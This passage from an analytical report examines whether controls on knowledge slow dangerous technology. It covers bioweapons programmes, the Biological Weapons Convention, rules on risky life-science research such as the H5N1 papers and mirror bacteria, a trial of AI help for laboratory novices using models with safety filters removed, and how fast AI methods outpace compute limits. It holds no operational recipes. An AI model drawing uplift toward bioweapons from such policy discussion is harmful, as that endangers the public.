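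Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. She is right about the terminology, but this does not resolve Hymans's worry. Armies rejected these weapons partly because they were slow and unreliable, and terrorists might tolerate both faults. But the material that leaked took a large state programme to produce, so the accident does not show that a small group could do the same.

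Hymans also suggests that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation may have helped it achieve something despite bad management, because scientists could keep out of Moscow's way. Iraq's programme began with a reasonable scientific base but was too small for its professionals to avoid political interference, and loyal members of the ruling party soon replaced them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this explanation because political minders sat in every Soviet facility, and because South Africa shows that leaving scientists alone doesn't guarantee good work. She credits a few directors and politicians who got around the system. Both explanations fit the evidence, but with only five programmes and perhaps a dozen possible causes, historians can't isolate one.

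Montgomery also concludes that the Soviet failure to make genetically engineered weapons is a poor test of whether anyone could make them, because so much else went wrong in the programme. A well-run team with modern tools might succeed where Biopreparat did not.

### Driving programmes underground

After 1972 any member that wanted biological weapons had to hide the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts this as a benefit of the treaty, though critics often count it against the treaty because hidden programmes are harder to find. Managers of an illegal programme choose people for loyalty, scatter their sites and restrict who may talk to whom. This cuts off the conversation through which tacit skill spreads, and the programme spends more money on worse science. On her account, the Convention slowed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes even though nobody enforced it.

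The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that the ban caused the damage is weaker than she and some of her reviewers suggest. The Soviet programme had lost its twenty-year lead by the 1960s, before the treaty existed. The Soviet government was secretive about all military research and would probably have hidden this work even without a ban. The lawful American programme also disappointed its sponsors. Alex Spelling, a historian who also reviewed the book, notes that the Soviet effort intensified sharply after 1972, so the treaty did not discourage Moscow from trying.

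The Manhattan Project was also secret, and it built an atomic bomb in about three years. Montgomery attributes some of its success to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who minimised bureaucracy at Los Alamos and encouraged scientists from different parts of the project to work together. Secrecy towards outsiders does much less harm when insiders can talk freely. A ban is most likely to slow a programme when its managers fear that their own staff could expose them. Pasechnik's defection showed that Soviet managers had good reason for that fear, although their system discouraged open discussion for many other reasons.

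The Convention may have done more to reduce the number of programmes. CBW Events observes that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. It is hard to tell how much it deserves, because the weapons were unpopular with armed forces that had tried them and many governments may never have wanted any. The treaty did make the weapons illegal for nearly every country, which gave cautious officials a reason to refuse a programme and meant that officials who wanted one had to disguise its purpose.

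The ban did not slow biology itself. Gene editing, DNA synthesis and other techniques developed while it was in force, and Article I did not restrict them.

### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It funded civilian research by former weapons scientists, including biologists from Biopreparat. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

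The exodus that governments feared never happened, but that does not prove the grants worked. Scientists might have stayed anyway for family, language or patriotism, and a few could have left unnoticed.

Better evidence comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The survey measured what people said they might do, and scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even so, it suggests that the grants made some scientists less willing to work in those countries.

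Choosing whom to pay was harder. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined a similar programme run by the US Department of Energy. More than half the scientists in the projects it reviewed had never claimed experience with weapons. Funding scientists who have no weapons skills does not stop dangerous knowledge from leaving the country, though it may benefit science.

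Spelling also notes that these schemes often re-employ scientists in groups, and that without close oversight they can preserve a team that a later government could put back to work on weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies that breaking up a team would destroy much of its shared skill, but it would also release individuals who may go abroad. Governments in the 1990s mostly chose to keep the scientists where they were, which was reasonable when the immediate fear was emigration.

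### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

The skill barrier would shrink if a beginner could get from a computer the coaching that an experienced colleague normally provides. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus common in gene therapy.

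The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the Internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the Internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen such requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main measure. A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

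Other measures tended to favour the AI group. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also combined all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the data. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction in the success rate to more than doubling it.

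Biologists usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it hard, but more than half of the group without AI managed it using only the Internet. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Video seems to convey some of the skill that written instructions leave out, so part of the barrier Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes may already be lower for basic techniques.

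The AI group had more trouble with a task that required correct genetic designs and the right materials, because the models often got both wrong. Those were mistakes in codified knowledge, which better models can correct without improving anyone's hands-on skills. Companies have since released much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

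The trial also left out much of what makes a weapons programme difficult. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, simplified some tasks and let participants attempt them separately. Participants did not have to find a supplier, manage a team, produce anything in bulk or hide from the police. Problems of that kind caused much of the trouble in the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum Shinrikyo programmes.

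## Restrictions on risky life-science research, 1975–2026

The Biological Weapons Convention bans hostile purposes but does not restrict research. An experiment with a good purpose can still produce a dangerous microbe, which might escape from the laboratory, and others might learn from the experiment how to make one. Scientists and their funders have therefore sometimes restricted such experiments, mostly openly, through professional agreement and conditions on grants.

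### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, Herbert Boyer of the University of California and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found a way to join DNA from different organisms and copy the product, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. One fear, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, was that a common laboratory bacterium carrying the wrong genes might transmit cancer.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist whose own plans had caused some of the worry, led a National Academy of Sciences committee that met in April 1974. That July it published a letter in three journals asking scientists to halt two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria types of drug resistance their species did not already have, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into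 bacteria. The committee added that work with other animal DNA should "not be undertaken lightly", but it left the rest of the field free to continue. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment had containment that matched its risk. Containment could mean a sealed laboratory, or bacteria too weak to survive outside one. A few experiments stayed off limits, including some with DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

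The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. Biologists came to think the hazards were smaller than they had feared, and from January 1979 NIH loosened the rules substantially. Within a few years it had exempted most routine experiments. The guidelines still bind institutions that take NIH money, as what NIH (2026) calls "a term and condition of award". NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and sets lighter requirements for low-risk research.

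Nearly everyone seems to have kept to the 1974 pause, although no law required it. The people who asked for it included the inventors of the technique, who were giving up experiments of their own. They asked for little, and they had already called for a meeting to reconsider the pause. They also did not ask for limits on publication. Unlike the secrecy that Joliot's team rejected in 1939, a pause on experiments deprives nobody of credit for finished work, and it delays all competitors equally if they all observe it.

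European biologists had less reason than Joliot to see this as an American scheme. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Berg described his work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where about eighty people argued about the hazards until midnight. The European Molecular Biology Organization ran its own advisory committee on recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1980.

The rules after Asilomar delayed some work for longer than the pause had. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, they affected where people worked and which method they chose, but one team still succeeded four years after Berg's letter. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because the American guidelines demanded stricter containment than Harvard could provide. His experiment failed. Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded, succeeded that year with private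 money and synthetic genes, which were not subject to the strictest rules.

### The bird-flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds.

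Fouchier had not evaded any rules. NIH had funded the project, his laboratory had been upgraded to meet the safety requirements, and he had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Koos van der Bruggen, who worked on that code, says in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier used the code when he began the project and believed he was following it. Van der Bruggen argues that a code makes scientists think about the risks but does not tell them whether a particular experiment is acceptable. The Asilomar norm had applied to specific, named experiments, which made it much easier to tell who was complying.

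Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and a group led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka sent a similar one to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals leave out some of the details because it feared that terrorists or a rogue scientist might use them. The board could not enforce its advice, but the journals delayed publication while the debate continued.

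In March 2012 the board reversed itself and accepted revised versions of the papers. The authors had supplied more information about their results, and officials had found no workable way to give the full details only to researchers who needed them. The *Nature* paper came out that spring and the *Science* paper in June. The board's request delayed publication by about six months at most.

A longer delay might not have achieved much more. Anyone who heard about the Malta talk already knew the virus could be made to spread this way, and two teams had reached similar results at about the same time. Withholding one team's methods would have kept them secret only until the other team published.

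In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu scientists also announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, which they extended until January 2013. The pause delayed new experiments for a year, but the two that had caused the alarm were already done. Van der Bruggen (2015) notes in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that the argument then shifted from terrorism to laboratory accidents. Editing a paper does not prevent an accident, so critics began to question whether anyone should do or fund the experiments at all.

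### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government learned of Fouchier's project from the row in the United States. Many officials wanted to block publication, but the only legal tool they could find was the European Union's export rules for dual-use goods and technology. Under those rules, sending the manuscript to an American journal could count as an export. No European government had demanded an export permit for a scientific paper before.

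Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, and eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012. By then the American board had changed its mind, so the licence requirement itself probably delayed him by only a few weeks.

The European rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. At other times he described it as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines, which sounds more like applied research. Van der Bruggen wondered whether purely fundamental research still existed in the life sciences, since researchers now think about applications from the start.

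Erasmus went to court over whether the government could require a licence to publish a paper. In September 2013 judges in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to require one. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no legal interest in the case. The appeals court did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could require a licence for a paper.

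The government treated the decision as a vindication, although it set aside the government's only court victory. Van der Bruggen thought scientists would still have to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. Uncertainty about the law favours the government, as it did after the *Progressive* case, because few researchers will risk prison to resolve it.

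The rule is also awkward to apply. Van der Bruggen pointed out that an author who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though foreigners could read the paper within minutes. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details in public, but he had already announced his main result in Malta. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent, independent board to advise scientists on such questions. The government declined in October 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise.

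### American funding rules

Fouchier's experiment was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new property. Most such research is routine and harmless. The American government has tried for more than a decade to define the dangerous part and decide whether to fund it.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Funding agencies reviewed certain experiments with listed microbes and toxins |
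| 2014 | Companion policy for institutions | Universities had to identify and review the same kinds of work |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | Funding pause | Stopped new grants for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Allowed funding after an extra review |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Merged and widened the earlier rules, with effect from May 2025 |
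| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Banned federal funding for such work |

The 2014 pause followed a summer of accidents in federal laboratories, where staff had mistakenly shipped live anthrax and a dangerous strain of influenza, and had discovered forgotten samples of smallpox. The pause lasted just over three years, but Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose work had started the dispute, waited longer for approval of new projects. The government had approved them by early 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

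Privately funded research could avoid these reviews. In 2022 critics asked why Boston University had not cleared a controversial coronavirus experiment with NIH. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and so did not have to ask for clearance.

The 2024 policy had little chance to work, because President Trump signed his executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The order called for a replacement within 120 days, but the White House took more than fourteen months to produce one. During that time, researchers had to obey a suspension without a settled rule on what would be allowed.

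NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and was not directly related to altering a microbe. This suggests that the suspension included much research that few people would call a pandemic threat.

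The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced extra review with a funding ban. The ban covers any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. The result must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". A single independent body will review any experiment that might fall under the ban and should report within 90 days.

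In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The researchers' good intentions would not exempt this work, although they would under the Biological Weapons Convention. But a footnote requires reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so the purpose of the work may still affect the decision.

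The new policy applies to any biological agent, whereas older policies relied heavily on lists of microbes. The change makes sense because no list can include an organism that nobody has made yet, but scientists will find it harder to tell in advance whether a project is lawful to fund. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, so many will probably avoid work that might be banned.

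Purely computational work remains exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, and the policy applies only if a proposal includes plans to make it. The ban therefore restricts laboratory work, where tacit skill matters most, but not most codified designs. The White House has promised a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

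The ban is again weakest on privately funded research. Institutions that take federal life-science funds must look for risky projects funded by others and report them each year, but those that take no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The U.S. Government concedes that stopping all such research would take further legislation. In a summary dated 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) reported only that officials would explore the options.

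American rules have also applied to foreign research funded by the United States. Fouchier had to meet NIH's requirements in Rotterdam because NIH was funding his work. The new policy forbids federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, such as China. This stops the United States from paying for a dangerous experiment there, but a foreign laboratory that finds another sponsor no longer has to follow American conditions.

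By mid-November 2026 the 40 suspended projects had lost more than a year. They were still waiting for NIH to issue its own requirements, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes for its researchers. The policy gives agencies two different deadlines for doing this, 17 November in one passage and mid-January 2027 in another. No suspended project is clearly known to have moved abroad or found a private sponsor, though a laboratory that did so would have little reason to publicize it.

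### The appeal against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and nobody yet knows how to make one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an appeal in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report, arguing that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds after studying the danger. The group estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was "at least a decade away" and would need large investments.

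Immune systems recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack it. These are predictions, since no mirror bacterium exists to test. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports that British scientific advisers cautioned that the same difference in shape could make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect people.

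The appeal has had a good deal of official support. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026. In July RAND, an American research institute, proposed a strategy for preventing anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss it. A footnote in the American funding ban classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. No government had passed a law against the work by September 2026, according to Huxiu, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban would be premature.

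Much of the difficulty in preventing mirror life is deciding where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the people calling for limits generally want to protect that research. But better ways to build large mirror molecules would also bring a mirror cell closer. Banning only the final step of creating the cell would let the necessary ideas and skills accumulate until that step became fairly easy, while banning the earlier steps would mean giving up possible medicines. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than people might expect, even though almost everyone in the field opposes creating the organism.

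It is too early to measure any delay, because the ability to build a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away. So far, the appeal has probably mainly affected the few people best placed to succeed. They are giving up a distant ambition, which is easier than abandoning a product or a half-finished experiment. The scientists who issued it also took a risk that Szilard had tried to avoid in 1939, since they showed everyone else that the idea was worth looking at. But without a warning, someone might have built a mirror bacterium without knowing the danger, and with a decade left to act, warning openly was probably the better choice.

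## How much AI progress depends on ideas rather than chips

Nobody can build a mirror bacterium by buying more equipment, because the missing ideas and skills cannot be bought. A company that wants a more capable AI model, however, can either look for a better method or run its existing method on more chips. Controls on AI ideas can therefore slow the field only to the extent that progress depends on better methods.

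### What goes into a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting text. A training run adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Researchers measure the computing power this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress. According to the report, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

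Someone trying to control AI would divide its inputs into equipment, ideas and practical skill. Customs officers can stop chips, but a better algorithm or a better way of choosing training text is an idea that can be described in a paper. The practical skill is needed to run large training jobs, where engineers must keep thousands of chips working together and choose settings that they can't work out from theory.

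There is little direct evidence on how much this skill matters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that one older training method was almost impossible to scale up except with small batches of data, but they cite other researchers who found settings that made it work nearly as well as its modern rival. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found large differences even between models from the same company. After they allowed for developer, date and compute, models near the top of the range got about 41 times as much out of their compute as models near the bottom. Skill probably explains some of that difference, but some models were built for purposes that the researchers' test didn't measure.

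### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually compare how well models perform with how much compute went into them, and attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The researchers started with a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from. They treated each later model as if it were larger and had learned from more text than it really had, and estimated how fast these adjustments had to grow each year to best fit the results. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed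 for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a yearly factor between 1.8 and 6.3.

That estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, one of the researchers behind the estimate concedes that this assumption is clearly false. Correcting it might lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

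Another problem is that standard tests become useless once models score nearly full marks. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale and placed 179 models on it. They assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F as C = k ln F + b, where b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they needed models that shared a method but differed in compute, and they had only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Estimating k from one Llama generation alone gives a factor of 4, and using another gives 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

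The highest of the well-known figures measures catch-up progress rather than progress at the frontier. It appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have argued for slower AI development. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Frontier progress is how much better the best models would become through better methods alone. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is possible, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's model.

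The author took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of several levels of ability, drew a line through the models that had each reached that level with less compute than any before. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. In an average that gave more weight to the levels the author trusted most, it fell by a factor of nearly 60 a year.

The individual lines range from about 2 to about 30,000. The steepest started with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. MIRI notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, although AI methods had not improved tenfold in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and one other expensive model lowers the weighted average to 44 but doesn't change the median. The author expected about 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

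According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see unpublished results, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Epoch AI's essayist guesses about 10x, with a range of 2x to 50x, after reviewing estimates whose error bars run from 1.1x to 300x. The evidence supports a rate of several times a year but not a more precise figure.

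### How a fixed limit on compute erodes

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, 100 times the limit. The table shows how much compute the same ability would need later.

| Years from now | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
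| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

The margin lasts a little over four years at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one. At MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16, it would last about 20 months. To keep the margin, the government would have to cut the limit by the same factor every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that dangerous training would also move to small groups of chips that nobody monitors. Limits on compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card were enough for such training.

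Catch-up rates apply if somebody has already built the dangerous model. If the limit stops everyone from building it, developers have no model to learn from and no proof that it can be built, so the margin should last longer. This gives a government a reason to act before the first such model exists.

### Ideas that pay off at scale

Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient, a gain of a little over threefold a year, which fits the 2024 estimate. Compute explained about 77 per cent of the top model's performance at the start and 88 per cent at the end. Better methods mattered much more for small models. The minimum compute a major developer needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

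Their data end with GPT-4.5, before most "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI points out that models have since improved without much growth in training compute. Methods may therefore have accounted for a larger share of progress in 2025 and 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas had produced the gains. The 2024 work implied that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without well-known innovations and found that together these improved efficiency less than tenfold. They estimated from other studies that the innovations they had not tested would improve it less than tenfold again.

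Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew as training runs got larger. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the gain from early Transformers was about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text added a gain of nearly fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gains.

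If that is right, language models did face a conceptual bottleneck, and one published design removed much of it. But people with few chips gained little. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new methods may have brought only a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold gain that chips would bring over ten years under Moore's law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which better methods help only developers with enough compute to use them. AI abilities would then stop improving once compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding better methods.

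The result depends on extrapolating from experiments on tiny models to training runs about 100,000 times as large, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test the effect of training data, which Epoch's essayist thinks may explain most of the progress. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If methods improved tenfold each year, its methods should be a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and with text that other models write for training. The way to prepare such data is an idea, but producing the data takes money and labour, and a company can keep the data private.

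### The compute needed to find an idea

Researchers have to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips might slow discovery as well. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, another study from MIRI, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into the original papers on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed almost none. Either a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 or a cap of eight H100s, a leading Nvidia AI chip, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. The inventors of the Transformer used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

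Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. But the compute behind a typical innovation is rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, by 2028 the median project will use about 10²⁴ FLOP, or hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might start to slow progress.

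The count leaves out failed experiments, follow-up tests at larger scale and closed companies' unpublished work, so the innovations took more computing power than it shows. But researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully. A larger problem is that Barnett counts every innovation equally. Gundlach and colleagues found that a few produced most of the gains, so losing half of the 36 could slow progress slightly or severely, depending on which ones were lost.

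Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic about what researchers can discover with few chips. A method that pays off only at scale may look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so limits on compute could hide it. For example, OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020 for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. The rule was wrong, partly because their experiments were too small, and Google's DeepMind laboratory corrected it in 2022.

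The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. A researcher can invent a method and try it out on a few chips, as the Transformer's inventors did, but needs many more to learn whether it is worth a full-sized training run. A country short of chips would probably still have plenty of ideas but have more trouble telling which ones were good.

### Commercial secrecy

Companies keep AI methods secret for commercial reasons, even when no government requires it. Barnett relied on Llama and DeepSeek because their developers had described the training in detail, and so missed whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had developed privately. Outsiders often do not know how much compute a leading model used. They know even less about post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data to estimate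 how fast it is improving.

Some of the secrets are valuable. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. These differences come from better data and help from stronger models as well as clever algorithms. But the researchers found that such advantages mainly let a company build small models cheaply. At the frontier, growth in compute mattered more, and they doubt that any company or country could stay ahead without better access to chips.

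### How long the lead lasts

The delay before others match the leaders gives a rough idea of how well the secrecy works. Researchers usually measure this delay with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer delay. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model to do well on those. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also behind the American frontier,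 though probably the best open-weight model at its release.

The choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The same article warns that private tests may overstate it, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may make the open models perform worse. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay in cyber abilities at six to seven months. Overall, four months is probably too short and eight is plausible.

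GCHQ led academic researchers in public-key cryptography by two to six years, and secrecy in AI appears to give a much shorter lead. The comparison is loose because the AI figures measure ability, and a follower can reach the same ability by another route while the leader's method stays secret for much longer.

### How followers catch up

Followers can catch up by reading papers, hiring people, rediscovering a method or training on another model's outputs. Nobody has worked out how much each of these affects how long they take.

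Published research clearly contributes to AI progress. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five and took the other twelve from others' published work. The true share of borrowed ideas may be higher, because developers tend to cite their own work.

Reasoning models are the clearest candidate for rediscovery. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 without publishing most of the method. DeepSeek appeared to match it within months while using less compute. By releasing o1, OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built. That may have been the most useful hint, and a company can't sell a reasoning model without revealing it.

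Staff take practical skill with them when they change jobs, but these moves leave few public traces. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT was released in 2022. The number who could take a secret to a competitor has presumably grown too. By contrast, the NSA's voluntary review had to cover only a few dozen cryptographers.

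Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, researchers made a smaller copy of the language model BERT that kept 97 per cent of its abilities and took only 3 per cent of the compute. The person doing this does not need to understand how the original works, which makes distillation unlike any of the ways nuclear or cryptographic secrets spread.

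Distillation depends on access to the stronger model, which a company can refuse. MIRI's post mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. Restrictions on papers or staff, however, would not stop a competitor from copying a model that anyone can use. A follower who relies on distillation will also find it hard to overtake the leader. One reader of the post argued that if most followers catch up through distillation, the high catch-up rates are less alarming for governments, because somebody must first use a great deal of compute to build the original.

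### Know-how held in models

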